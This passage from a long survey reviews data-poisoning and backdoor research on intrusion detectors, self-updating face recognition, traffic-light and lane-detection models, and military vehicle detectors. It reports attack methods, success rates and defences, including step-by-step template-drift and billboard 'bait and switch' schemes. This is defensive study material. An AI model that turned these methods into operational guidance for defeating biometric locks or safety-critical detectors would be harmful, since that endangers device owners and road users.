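All of these tests used practice websites with generated traffic. They support the claim that unfiltered learning from live requests is unsafe, but the exact thresholds may not apply to a real site.

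### Backdoors that need access to the training set

Other studies assume that the attacker can edit the training data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the defence company Thales in Germany, trained a neural network on 80% of the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset. They altered features such as duration in existing records, and report backdoors after changing as little as 0.001% of the training data.

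The paper doesn't give the number of altered records, but 80% of the full dataset is about 13 million records, so 0.001% would be about 130. The true number may be lower because invalid records were removed first. The table shows the results for brute-force attacks before and after a repair.

| Training data altered | Records, at most | Success rate | Success rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
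| 0.001% | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 260 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 650 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 1,300 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 6,500 | 100% | 1% |

For this attack, a poisoning rate of 0.001% produced a weak backdoor, and it took 0.005% to produce one that always worked. Some features needed less poisoning. When the researchers altered two packet-rate features together, the average success rate was close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates they tried. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 97% in these tests.

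The study covers four types of attack, all common. Its diagnosis assumes that the attacker wants attacks to pass as benign, so the poisoned records belong to the benign class, where 130 records are about 0.001% of nearly 11 million. If an attacker could add the same 130 records to the web-attack class, which has about 780 training records, they would make up 14% of it.

To find the trigger, the researchers change one feature at a time and look for the smallest change that makes most attacks pass as benign. Clean detectors are also very sensitive to some features, and in one poisoned model the feature they had poisoned ranked only 21st. They therefore repeat the search on a baseline model of the same design, trained on a small set of records they assume to be clean, and compare the two.

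For each feature, let d be the difference between the two models in the size of the change needed, and a the difference in the success rate. After scaling both so that the largest value is 1, the suspicion score is

(d + a + √(d² + a²)) / 3

In one test, the poisoned feature, the connection's duration, ranked first with a score of 1.07, and the next feature scored 0.67. In another, the poisoned feature, a measure of the gaps between packets, ranked second with 0.89, behind an untouched packet-rate feature with 0.91. The method can therefore narrow the search, but it does not always rank the poisoned feature first.

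The owner can then delete or correct the records that show the suspicious pattern and retrain the model. Alternatively, the owner can prune the model by switching off the neurons that respond most to the trigger and retraining briefly on clean data. The published results cover only pruning, which nearly removed the backdoor at every level except 0.005%, the lowest level at which the attack always worked.

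These results show how little poison a flow-based detector needs to learn a backdoor, but not that an outsider could supply it by sending traffic. Someone who edits a record can change a connection's duration without changing its packet rate, whereas on a real network the rate is the number of packets divided by the duration. The attacker in Severi and colleagues' study had to keep such related values consistent, and the main results required poisoning 0.1% to 1% of the training examples. This figure and the earlier one come from different datasets and ways of summarising traffic, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much editing access reduces the poison needed.

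*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) is more explicit about the access it assumes the attacker has. The attacker inserts the trigger and changes the label, for instance by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public hosting site or bribing annotators. The victim may still be the one who downloads the dataset, but this is ordinary poisoning because the attacker has falsified the labels.

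*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND's public catalogue that comes from SPARTA, covers poisoning of telemetry, the measurements a monitoring system learns from. It lists clean-label backdoors, false labels, and biased sampling that suppresses "rare-but-critical signatures". Biased sampling is the most direct threat to a scarce class, because when an owner has few recordings of an attack, losing a handful can remove most of what the detector learns from. But an attacker who can only send traffic cannot remove recordings.

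The entry describes no actual incident. An older version in SPARTA gives the example of an attacker with access to an intrusion detector's training dataset. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data*, which comes from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists two methods, compromising the supply chain and poisoning the data after breaking into the system. Neither source describes an attacker who sends harmless traffic to a network and waits for its owner to record it.

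## Face recognition that updates its stored templates

A phone that unlocks with its owner's face keeps learning from the pictures it takes during use. Its record of the owner may come from as few as ten pictures, in which case an attacker who adds ten more has supplied half of them.

### Templates and why they change

A face recognition system uses a neural network, which its maker trained earlier on other people's faces, to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. An embedding works like a position in space, with pictures of the same person lying much closer together than pictures of different people. At enrolment, the system stores one or more embeddings of the user as a template. At each login, it accepts the person if the distance between the new embedding and the template is below a threshold.

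Templates stay small because people enrol in one short session and extra samples use memory and computing time, as Orru notes in a doctoral thesis. A few pictures cannot cover every angle, beard and kind of lighting, or show how a face will age. Many systems therefore add embeddings from later logins. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may keep the data from a successful match if its quality is good enough. Optic ID, which recognises the iris of an Apple headset's wearer, updates its template after every successful login (Apple's *Biometric security*).

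Updating the template creates a small retraining loop. The network's weights stay the same, but the template determines who gets in. No human labels the faces, and the system treats any face it accepts as the owner's. When it accepts a disguised attacker, that label is false, whereas the moderators in the marketplace example labelled every orchid correctly. The attack otherwise resembles self-poisoning, since the system collects the attacker's examples under its normal rules and has few others to compare them with.

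### Moving the average

The simplest template is the average of n stored embeddings. When the system accepts a new embedding x, it moves the average c to

c + (x − c) / n

Some systems keep n fixed, so older samples gradually lose their influence. Others keep every sample, so n grows by one with each update and later samples count for less.

Suppose the system accepts any face within a distance of 1 from the average. The owner's average is at 0 and the attacker's face is at 2, so the system rejects it. The attacker then presents a disguised face at 1, which is at the limit. With n fixed at 10, the average moves to 0.1, and the system will now accept a face at 1.1. The attacker presents a disguised face there, and the average moves to 0.2. After ten presentations the average is at 1, and the attacker can log in without a disguise.

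If the system keeps every sample, the steps shrink to 1/11, 1/12 and so on, and the attacker needs 19 presentations. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* proves that, in general, i presentations move the average by i/n when n is fixed and by at most ln(1 + i/n) when the system keeps every sample. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Samples at enrolment | Attacker at 2, n fixed | Attacker at 2, all kept | Attacker at 4, n fixed | Attacker at 4, all kept |
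|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 106 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 30 | 201 |
| 100 | 100 | 173 | 300 | 1,919 |

The attacker's work grows roughly in proportion to the number of enrolled samples, so a small template is easier to move.

These figures assume that the owner never logs in during the attack. The owner's logins pull the average back, and with n fixed, an attacker who supplies a fraction v of all updates can move it by no more than v / (1 − v) on average. To move it by 1, the attacker must therefore supply at least half of all updates. Apple says that people often need to access their devices more than a hundred times a day, so an attacker who managed one presentation a day would barely shift the average if every login by the owner also updated it.

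A face recognition system can compare each new face with the closest stored sample instead of with the average. A single stored sample at 1 is then enough to admit a face at 2, however many samples of the owner the system also holds.

### From printed faces to coloured glasses

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012), in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, tested the moving-average attack on webcam pictures of 40 people. Each template was the average of ten pictures. The simulated attacker knew everything about the system and presented a series of fake faces that could be printed on paper. With n fixed, five fakes were enough for the system to accept the attacker's real face 10% to 20% of the time. After ten fakes, the acceptance rate approached 50% for most victims. Starting the template with five pictures instead of ten halved the number of fakes needed.

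Their system updated a template only when a face matched it very closely. This rule did not stop an attacker who knew the threshold, but most users' own pictures never matched closely enough. Such a rule can therefore block the honest updates that would pull the average back. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person and to attackers who know less.

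*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes a poisoning attack for someone who has to appear in person. The paper points out that an attacker who can fool a camera with a printed face has little need for poisoning, because a printed picture of the victim would unlock the device at any time. In its attack, the attacker wears glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame, computed to make the network place the attacker's face nearer the victim's. The first pair has to bring the attacker's face close enough for the system to accept it. As the template shifts, the attacker switches to glasses with a weaker effect, until the system accepts the attacker's bare face.

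The attacker has one photograph of the victim and doesn't know the stored template, but in the main test does know the network, the matching rule and the threshold. The attacker judges how strong each pair of glasses must be by first trying the attack on other people's pictures. The system accepted about 80% of the faces chosen this way.

The researchers simulated 1,000 attacker-victim pairs, with ten enrolment pictures per victim and a system that kept every sample it accepted. They counted an attack as successful if the system then accepted more than half of the pictures of the attacker without glasses. The table gives the range of success rates across three networks. The presentation counts include any that the system refused.

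| Matching rule | After 1 presentation | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent samples count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Boundary fitted around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
| Closest sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |

With plain averaging, the attacker had to supply up to half of the template for most attacks to succeed. With closest-sample matching, one poisoned sample in eleven (9%) was often enough, so the share of poisoned samples is a poor measure of risk under that rule.

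The owner would probably not notice the attack on Lovisotto and colleagues' system. It kept the owner's original samples, and its error rates for the owner and for other people hardly changed. In the 2012 experiment, however, the system rejected many victims more often after ten fakes, partly because the old samples had lost their influence.

The attack worked far less well when the attacker had to compute the glasses on a different network from the target system's. Success rates after ten presentations ranged from 5% to 30%, mostly because the system never accepted the disguised face. Even these rates may be too high, since the attacker still used the target system to estimate how strong the glasses had to be. All the tests added the glasses to photographs digitally, so they don't show that a person could carry out the attack on a real phone. The researchers acknowledge that the attack requires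 finer control over the disguise than ordinary impersonation does.

Fingerprint systems that update themselves have a similar weakness. In *LOPA* (2020), poisoning reduced a system's acceptance rate for genuine fingerprints by 42.86%, which locks owners out but doesn't necessarily give the attacker access.

### Checking the direction of updates

An attacker has to keep pulling the template towards one particular face, while honest changes are usually more varied. Lovisotto and colleagues built a detector that compares the directions of successive updates. If d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the template's average and two consecutive new samples, it calculates

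cos θ = (d₁ · d₂) / (|d₁| |d₂|)

The result is 1 when both samples lie in the same direction from the average and 0 when the directions are at right angles. In two dimensions, poisoned samples offset from the average by (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) score 0.99, while honest samples offset by (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.2, 0.3) score −0.26. The detector flags pairs that score above a threshold.

Some legitimate changes, such as growing a beard, also move all of a person's later pictures in a consistent direction. An earlier defence by Biggio and colleagues discarded any run of updates that quickly moved the average too far, so it could have rejected updates showing the new beard too. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested their detector on more than 1.1 million legitimate updates, grouped by what the pictures had in common. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the percentage of poisoned updates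 the detector misses when it is set to wrongly flag the same percentage of legitimate ones.

| What the honest pictures shared | Equal error rate across three networks |
|---|---|
| Similar age | 4.5–7.1% |
| Similar pose | 4.0–6.3% |
| Facial hair | 4.8–7.6% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 11.3–14.6% |
| All groups together | 5.4–7.9% |

A false alarm stops the template from learning from that login but doesn't lock the owner out. This mainly affects people whose appearance has changed permanently, who need the update most. For people wearing glasses or sunglasses, the system would reject up to about one in seven legitimate updates.

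With the threshold set at the equal error rate for all groups combined, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks by the second poisoned sample. At that point, a system that averaged its samples accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

The detector is likely to be less useful with closest-sample matching, where the attacker can often log in after adding just one poisoned sample. That login would add a second sample in the same direction and might trigger the detector, but the phone would already be unlocked. The test also used uninterrupted series of poisoned samples. If the owner logged in between the attacker's attempts, the poisoned samples would no longer be consecutive, so a practical detector would probably have to compare each update with several earlier ones.

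### How newer systems limit updates

*Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (Huang and Xiang, 2026) proposes a system for roadside cameras that recognises cyclists from the side. It starts with one front-facing picture of each person and automatically adds up to 30 samples from later sightings. In simulated 45-degree side views, accuracy rose from 71% with the original picture alone to 94.5% with four samples.

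The system never deletes the original picture, and it discards the oldest of the others when it reaches the limit. This keeps the genuine person in the template but doesn't stop an attacker from being added. The system also uses closest-sample matching and saves only faces that differ noticeably from those it already has. An attacker's intermediate faces would meet that condition. Huang and Xiang did not test the system against poisoning.

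Apple says that Face ID discards new face data after a finite number of matches, whereas the system that Lovisotto and colleagues attacked kept everything. A planted sample would expire, although the attacker's own successful logins might replace it with new ones. If a face narrowly fails to match, Face ID learns from it only if the person enters the passcode immediately afterwards. This requirement stops a stranger in disguise, but not a relative who looks like the owner and knows the passcode.

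Face ID also has defences that the simulated systems lacked. It checks that the person's eyes are open and directed at the device, measures the depth of the face with infrared dots, and uses a separate network to detect photographs and masks. Glasses designed to fool a network that uses colour pictures would probably affect depth and infrared images differently. The attention check alone wouldn't stop the attack, because the person wearing the glasses is looking at the phone.

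Keeping the template secret may offer less protection than it seems to. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, recovered encrypted templates using only the system's yes-or-no answers. Their method bypasses the camera and submits embeddings directly. For an embedding of 512 numbers, it would take more than 5,000 attempts, even with only ten guesses for each point it has to locate. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) reports cutting the number of attempts by over 80%. Such attacks are a greater concern for online services than for a phone that asks for the passcode after five failures.

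A system without automatic updates could ask its users to enrol again from time to time. Ageing alone wouldn't require adults to do this often. Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti (2025), in *Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates*, found that templates compressed to 64 bits changed by a median of only 1.4 bits per decade, and they suggest enrolling again every five to ten years. Young children would have to enrol again far more often. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), with the threshold set to accept 0.1% of impostors, the best system recognised fewer than half of the children's pictures at the first session after enrolment, and accuracy fell further over two years.

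## A traffic-light classifier retrained in a new city

A company that brings its self-driving cars to a new city may have thousands of pictures of traffic lights but none from that city. Its cars have to record the local lights on the street, where an attacker can change part of the scenery and so affect the pictures. In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) tested what an attacker could do with that control. Their attack is one of the closest matches to self-poisoning in the literature, because the company's own car collects the pictures, people label every light correctly, and the attacker never touches a file.

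### Billboards that change with the lights

The researchers trained a neural network to tell red, yellow and green traffic lights apart, using pictures of the 24 lights in town A of CARLA, a driving simulator. The classifier was right on 99.57% of test pictures from town A but only 65.51% from town B, which has 37 lights. This drop gives the owner a good reason to collect pictures in town B and retrain.

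In the first stage of the attack, the bait, the attacker installs electronic billboards beside some of town B's lights, or buys advertising space on existing ones. While the car is collecting data, each billboard shows a dog when its light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. The labeller sees a green light and correctly writes "green". After the retrained cars go into service, the attacker begins the second stage, the switch, and shows the cat with green, the fish with red and the dog with yellow. The lights work normally throughout.

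The billboards lowered the classifier's accuracy only if they had been in its training data. After retraining on clean data, it scored 98.25% on images of town B that included the billboards. The table shows its accuracy after the attacker had poisoned the training data and switched the pictures on the billboards.

| Lights poisoned in training | Share of town B's lights | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy at other lights | Accuracy with billboards moved |
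|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 14% | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 24% | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 49% | 62% | 63% | 60% |
| 37 | 100% | 33.89% | None left to test | 35% |

With nine poisoned lights, the retrained classifier did slightly worse under attack than the old one had. With all 37, it did about as well as random guessing. A classifier that always followed the billboards would have scored 0%, though, so this one was probably still using the lights to some extent.

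The attack also worked at lights that had no billboard during training. The paper's text describes those results as coming from other locations, but its chart labels them "all locations". If the chart is right and every light supplied the same number of test pictures, accuracy at the other lights would be at most three percentage points higher than the table shows. Moving the billboards by a few metres or replacing the animals with other images made little difference.

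Owners often retrain only the last layers of a network, which is cheaper. Patel and colleagues tried this with 18 poisoned lights.

| Layers retrained | Share of the network's weights | Accuracy at poisoned lights | Accuracy at all lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer and final classification layer | 21% | 73.66% | 77.64% |
| Last two convolutional layers and final classification layer | 42% | 65.66% | 69.90% |
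| All | 100% | 62.41% | 62.43% |

Retraining less of the network reduced the damage but left a serious weakness. The partly retrained classifiers may also have learned less about town B's real lights, but the paper doesn't report how well they did without an attack.

### Why the classifier learns the billboard

Patel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of training a deep network to learn only causal relationships. At a poisoned light, the dog is as reliable a sign of "green" as the green lamp.

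The billboard is also much easier to see. In a simple camera model, an object of width W at distance d covers

f × W / d

pixels across, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The researchers saved pictures taken up to 35 metres from a light. With an illustrative focal length of 500 pixels, a lamp 30 centimetres wide covers about 4 pixels across at that distance, and a billboard 3 metres wide covers about 43. The billboard therefore takes up roughly a hundred times the area.

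Scarce training data probably makes the classifier rely even more on the billboard. In the blue-cloth calculation, the spurious feature filled whatever gap the genuine features left, and a classifier that gets a third of town B's pictures wrong has a large gap to fill. If town B's lights had looked like town A's, the classifier would have had much less left to learn and the billboards might have mattered less, though the researchers did not test this.

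As with the blue cloth, clean examples don't correct the problem if none of them shows a dog beside a red light.

The attacker can also poison every picture of a light by putting up a billboard at that light, whereas the orchid smuggler could only add photographs to the forty clean ones. With billboards at all 37 lights, the poison share of each class in the town B data reaches 100%. Driving past the same lights again doesn't dilute the poison, because each pass records the billboards again.

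For the same reason, the number of pictures is a poor guide to how much the owner knows about town B. The poisoned dataset has 37,200 pictures, or about 1,000 per light. The simulated car recorded 60 frames a second, so the pictures could come from little more than ten minutes of driving near traffic lights, with many frames almost identical. Because the dataset covers few places despite its many pictures, three billboards can poison about 3,000 of them.

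### How far the result reaches

In this short study, the researchers used one simulator and one network design, and tested no defence. They write that they ran the main experiment three times with different billboard locations, but they mention five experiments in a chart caption, so it is unclear how many runs the averages cover.

On a real street, the attacker would need to control several billboards for the whole collection period, without knowing when that period would end. It would also need to read each light's colour and change the billboard's picture at the same moment. An advertiser renting one of several rotating slots couldn't do this. An attacker who puts a patch on its own military vehicles would at least control the object that carries the feature.

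The simulated classifier received a view of the street from a single camera. If a system instead located the traffic light and classified a close crop of it, the crop might contain very little of the billboard. More cameras might not help, since they could record the same billboard. People labeling video are more likely to notice the pattern than people labeling single frames, because they can see the billboard change with the light.

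These limits make the exact accuracy figures a weak guide to performance in real cars. But the experiment shows that correct labels don't protect a classifier from this kind of poisoning, even when only 8% of the locations have the planted feature.

### Physical objects that need no digital editing

An ordinary object can fail completely as a backdoor trigger at a similar poison share. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, trained a face recognition classifier on photographs of ten volunteers. In their simplest test, they added correctly labelled photographs of one person wearing sunglasses and checked whether the classifier mistook a second person in sunglasses for the first. When these photographs made up 5% or 10% of the first person's class, the success rate was 0% for four of the five pairs of people.

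For the fifth pair, the success rate was 35% at the lower share and 81.5% at the higher. But 26% of attempts succeeded without any poison, perhaps because the target's own eyeglasses looked like the sunglasses. A planted object may therefore work better if it resembles something already in the class's images.

The contrast with the billboards fits the idea that poorly learned classes are easier to poison. Dao and colleagues started with a network already trained on many other faces, and it recognised ordinary pictures of the volunteers more than 99% of the time. But the attacks also used very different numbers of examples. The volunteers had about 334 clean photographs each on average, so 10% is only a few dozen, compared with thousands of billboard pictures. The goals differed too, since the billboard attack only had to make the classifier wrong, while the sunglasses attack had to make it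 give one particular wrong name.

The same researchers got much higher success rates by adding faint computed changes to photographs that didn't show the trigger. At the stronger of two settings and a 10% share, their best method succeeded at least 97% of the time with sunglasses, but no more than 36% with a tennis ball beside a cat. They suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover the eyes, which the classifier relies on, while a tennis ball leaves the cat's features visible. The attacker must edit part of the dataset to use this method, so wearing sunglasses in front of a camera isn't enough.

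### Which driving attacks need access to the dataset

Most later studies of driving systems use objects that could stand on a real road but still give the attacker access to stored data. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones, one upright and one lying down, as the trigger. Their attacker is a dishonest data supplier or labelling company. In one version, the attacker adds the cones to 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images and draws the lane lines in those images in the wrong direction. Four kinds of lane detector then misjudged the direction of travel by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees when the cones were present. A 23-degree error would take a car about 4 metres sideways over 10 metres of travel.

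Their second version appears to have correct labels. The attacker alters the pixels of, for example, a right-hand bend so that the image looks normal at full size but turns into a left-hand bend with cones when the training software shrinks it. A person who checks the original sees nothing wrong, but the model learns from the shrunken image, which still has the label for a right-hand bend. This is not self-poisoning, because real cones on a road could not produce such an image. Han and colleagues also placed real cones in front of two vehicles, one of which turned the wrong way and hit trees, but they had poisoned the training data digitally.

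*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the training dataset and knows which model the owner will use. The attacker uses an image generator to paint a patch of mud or a traffic cone where the model is most sensitive. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack worked on 57 of 100 pictures of real cones on closed roads. Retraining one poisoned model on clean data reduced the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%, so clean data collected later may not remove an existing backdoor.

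The attack in *Mirage* is more similar to the one in *Bait and Switch*. Its attacker is meant to place an object on cars that data-collection vehicles will pass. The experiment, however, added the object's laser-scan points digitally to recordings from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. After training on 3,260 frames, 16 of them poisoned, the detector mistook 73% of pedestrians and cyclists carrying the trigger for cars. With a ball of randomly placed points instead of the computed trigger, the figure was still 42%, so much of the effect didn't depend on the trigger's design. The computed trigger also began as a ball of points two metres across, which would be hard to hide on a car. The experiment doesn't show whether the attack would work with a physical object.

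In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the attacker knows the training set and faintly alters some of its images so that the model later misclassifies a particular car from many angles. The attack uses no trigger, and the real car appears only after training.

Other studies use moving triggers. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a model that predicts how a street scene will develop. The attacker edits video clips so that a yellow delivery rider appears in the earlier frames and vanishes from the later ones, which teaches the model to expect a clear road. An actor on a bicycle couldn't poison the data this way, because an unedited recording would keep showing the rider. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is a particular path driven by nearby vehicles. Other drivers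 could follow that path on a real road, although the tests were in simulation.

A fleet can also use federated learning, in which each car trains on its own data and sends the company only the changes to the model. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests a backdoor in such a system, but the attacker alters the path the model is supposed to predict, which amounts to writing a false label. The model didn't learn the trigger when only a small portion of the data was poisoned.

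### Can data augmentation protect a driving dataset?

Owners with too few recordings often use data augmentation to get more from them. On its own, this doesn't dilute poison. If the owner makes k altered copies of every example, the poison share of the class becomes

km / (kn + km) = m / (n + m)

which is the same as before. Augmentation helps only if it damages the planted feature more than the genuine ones.

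Some kinds of data augmentation seem to counter poisoning. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) reports good results with mixup, which blends two training pictures, and CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another. But *SoK* (2026), a review, cites a claim that one kind of poison withstands both methods, and concludes that the effect of augmentation on poisoning is unpredictable.

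The error-minimising attack adds faint noise that makes training pictures very easy to fit, so the network learns the noise instead of the object. Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran this attack on traffic-sign classifiers and proposed an augmentation-based training method to counter it. A billboard is a very different target, however. Blurring or recolouring a picture may destroy faint noise, but a large picture of a dog would probably survive better than a small green lamp.

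Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* that augmentation can even make poisoning worse. They augmented point clouds, the sets of surface points that a laser scanner records, with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones.

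The attacker deleted half the points from some training objects of one class and left their labels unchanged. The researchers trained one classifier on the original objects and another on objects generated by a GAN trained on the poisoned set. Both training sets had 1,500 objects per class. At a 40% poisoning rate, the published attack success rate was 5.8% without the GAN and 17.6% with it.

Those rates understate the damage to the attacked class because they are the additional misses divided by all 600 test objects, and only 300 of those objects belong to that class. The rates in the table use 300 as the denominator.

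| Poisoning rate | Additional objects missed, original training data | Additional objects missed, GAN training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 13% |
| 20% | 6% | 24% |
| 40% | 12% | 35% |

The GAN seems to have learned the damaged shapes and reproduced them. The paper focuses on driving, but its objects were computer-designed models from the ModelNet dataset, not recordings from a road. The artificial objects replaced the originals instead of adding to them, and an attacker would need access to the files to delete points. The experiment is therefore a warning about generated training data and has little bearing on simpler methods such as cropping.

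In town B, a generator trained on the car's pictures would probably produce more dogs beside green lights. The owner could instead paste the billboard images into pictures at random, so the dog appeared equally often with every light colour and no longer predicted any of them. None of these studies tested that, and the owner would first have to suspect the billboards.

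## Military detectors trained on images of an opponent's vehicles

An army decides what its own vehicles look like, so it can plant a feature in another military's training data. If that military photographs the vehicles and trains a detector on the pictures, anything painted on them becomes part of the training data. A detector is a model that finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and labels it with a class.

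### The argument from control over one's own appearance

The argument has three premises:

1. The detector's owner has few images of the opponent's equipment.
2. The opponent decides how the equipment looks and when anyone sees it.
3. A detector trained on those images may learn paint, patches or decoys as part of the class.

Suppose an army paints a white band around the turret of every new tank before showing it in a parade or exercise. Foreign analysts collect the pictures and correctly label them "tank", and a detector trained on them learns to rely partly on the band. Shortly before a war, the army paints over the bands, and the detector misses some of the tanks. The army could also paint the band on trucks or inflatable dummies to draw fire away from its tanks.

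*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a master's thesis at the US Marine Corps University, describes a similar threat to a defender who trains a vehicle classifier on correctly labelled pictures from open sources, as in a French proposal. The attacker can add altered but correctly labelled pictures to those sources, or change the camouflage or outline of vehicles in the field. The white band combines the two methods, because the altered pictures are photographs of the real vehicle.

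Strom also points out that military deception usually involves large, noticeable changes, such as covering a tank in foliage. A labeller expects paint and branches on a tank, so a conspicuous planted feature may not look suspicious.

### Where else the owner can get images

Public data supports the first premise. For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built their own dataset to test poisoning on a military detector because so few military datasets were available. Theirs has 1,456 images, compared with 328,000 in MS COCO, a standard dataset of everyday objects.

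Armies also have secret images, so a shortage of public data doesn't prove that they are short of images. A 2022 article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes satellites and drones that already produce more imagery than analysts can handle. A shortage of images is most plausible for a vehicle that has just entered service or a variant that few people have seen.

The second premise is only partly true. The opponent chooses what to show in a parade, but a satellite can photograph a depot without permission, so its army would have to keep the bands on every visible tank until the owner trained the detector, without knowing when that would happen.

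Other countries may also buy the same tank and paint it themselves. The owner can collect pictures of these tanks without the band from exercises and parades, although an export version can differ from the opponent's own. If the owner has only 200 pictures, all with the band, adding 50 of unmarked exported tanks lowers the poisoned share from 100% to 80%.

A captured tank is more useful because the detector's owner can photograph it from every angle, with and without the band. Training on both sets of pictures teaches the detector to recognize a tank without the band. But many tanks are captured only after the fighting starts, when the opponent has already painted over the bands. A thousand pictures of one captured tank also show little variety, like the thousand pictures of each traffic light in town B.

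Older designs are easier to obtain. MSTAR, a US Air Force collection of radar images that researchers still use, includes the Soviet-designed T-62 tank.

The owner can also generate images without having a tank. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) uses simulated radar images of the T-72 tank and the BTR-60 armoured carrier. In a simulation, the owner controls the vehicle's appearance. However, the classifier in that study slightly overfitted the simulated T-72 images, learning some details too specific to them. An owner who models a new tank from parade photographs may also copy the band into the simulation.

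Even if the attack works, it may not work for long, because once the fighting starts the owner can collect pictures of tanks without bands and retrain the detector. As with the worm's useless tokens, dropping a feature only works against models trained before the change. The opponent may still consider it worthwhile to paint the bands for an advantage in the first days of a war.

The third premise has the least evidence. Billboards misled a traffic-light classifier in simulation, but sunglasses mostly failed as a trigger on real faces. A detector already trained on many kinds of tank can probably recognise a new one by its tracks and gun. The band would matter more if the detector had to distinguish two similar vehicles, because their genuine features would be less useful for telling them apart.

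Decoys raise a separate problem because analysts may mislabel them. If an analyst mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one and labels it "tank", the detector may learn what the opponent's dummies look like and report them as tanks. The same kind of false label arises when a phone accepts a disguised face as its owner's. If the analyst recognises the dummy and labels it "decoy", the picture helps the detector.

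### Changing the training data or changing the target

Ordinary camouflage is an alternative to poisoning that needs no access to anyone's training data. Strom compared the two in a simulation that used points from two clusters in place of pictures. He classified the points with linear discriminant analysis, which separates the clusters with a straight line. He measured how far he had to move a target point to get it misclassified, and how far he had to move a single training point to get the same result.

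Over 10,000 trials, the change to the training point was about 165 times larger on average. Poisoning one point also reduced the classifier's accuracy to 77.5% of its earlier level, a drop that an owner would probably notice.

A simpler classifier shows why one training example has so little influence, and why it has more when data is scarce. Suppose the classifier measures a single property and puts its boundary halfway between the average tank and the average truck. One tank is on the tank side, at a distance δ from the boundary. To disguise it as a truck, the opponent has to change that property by slightly more than δ.

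To get the same result through training, the opponent has to move the boundary by δ. If the owner has n pictures of tanks, changing one of them by Δ moves the tank average by Δ/n and the boundary by Δ/(2n). The change therefore has to be

Δ = 2nδ

With 80 pictures, one of them has to change by 160 times as much as the disguise. With 10, the factor is 20. If the opponent changes m of the n pictures by the same amount, each needs a change of only

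2nδ / m

If the opponent controls every picture, m = n and each picture has to change by only 2δ, twice as much as the disguise. The change has to make the tanks look less like trucks than they really do, so that an ordinary tank falls on the truck side of the boundary when the opponent removes the band.

This calculation assumes that the classifier uses only one property. A real detector uses many, and may recognise the tank from properties the opponent did not change. Strom also assumed that the attacker knew the training data and the algorithm. He found that an attacker who knew only the general distribution of the data was at a considerable disadvantage.

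### The TNO study of military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues tested poisoning on pictures of actual military vehicles. Their dataset, MilCivVeh, combines publicly available online material. Its 1,456 images contain 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. Most were taken from ground level and show fairly large vehicles, whereas many military detectors have to find small vehicles from the air.

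The researchers used a modified version of BadDet, a 2022 backdoor attack on detectors. The original attack places a 49-by-49-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 30% of the training images and changes the labels in those images to a class the attacker chooses. The patch should later make the detector assign other objects to that class.

In the modified attack, the chosen class was "military truck". The researchers poisoned 20%, 30% or 40% of the training images and tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. Instead of pasting the patch over the picture, they blended it in. If x is the original part of the image and p is the patch, the result is

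0.2x + 0.8p

They then trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector, both pretrained on other images. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of objects it finds.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
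| YOLOv3 | 0% | Not applicable | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
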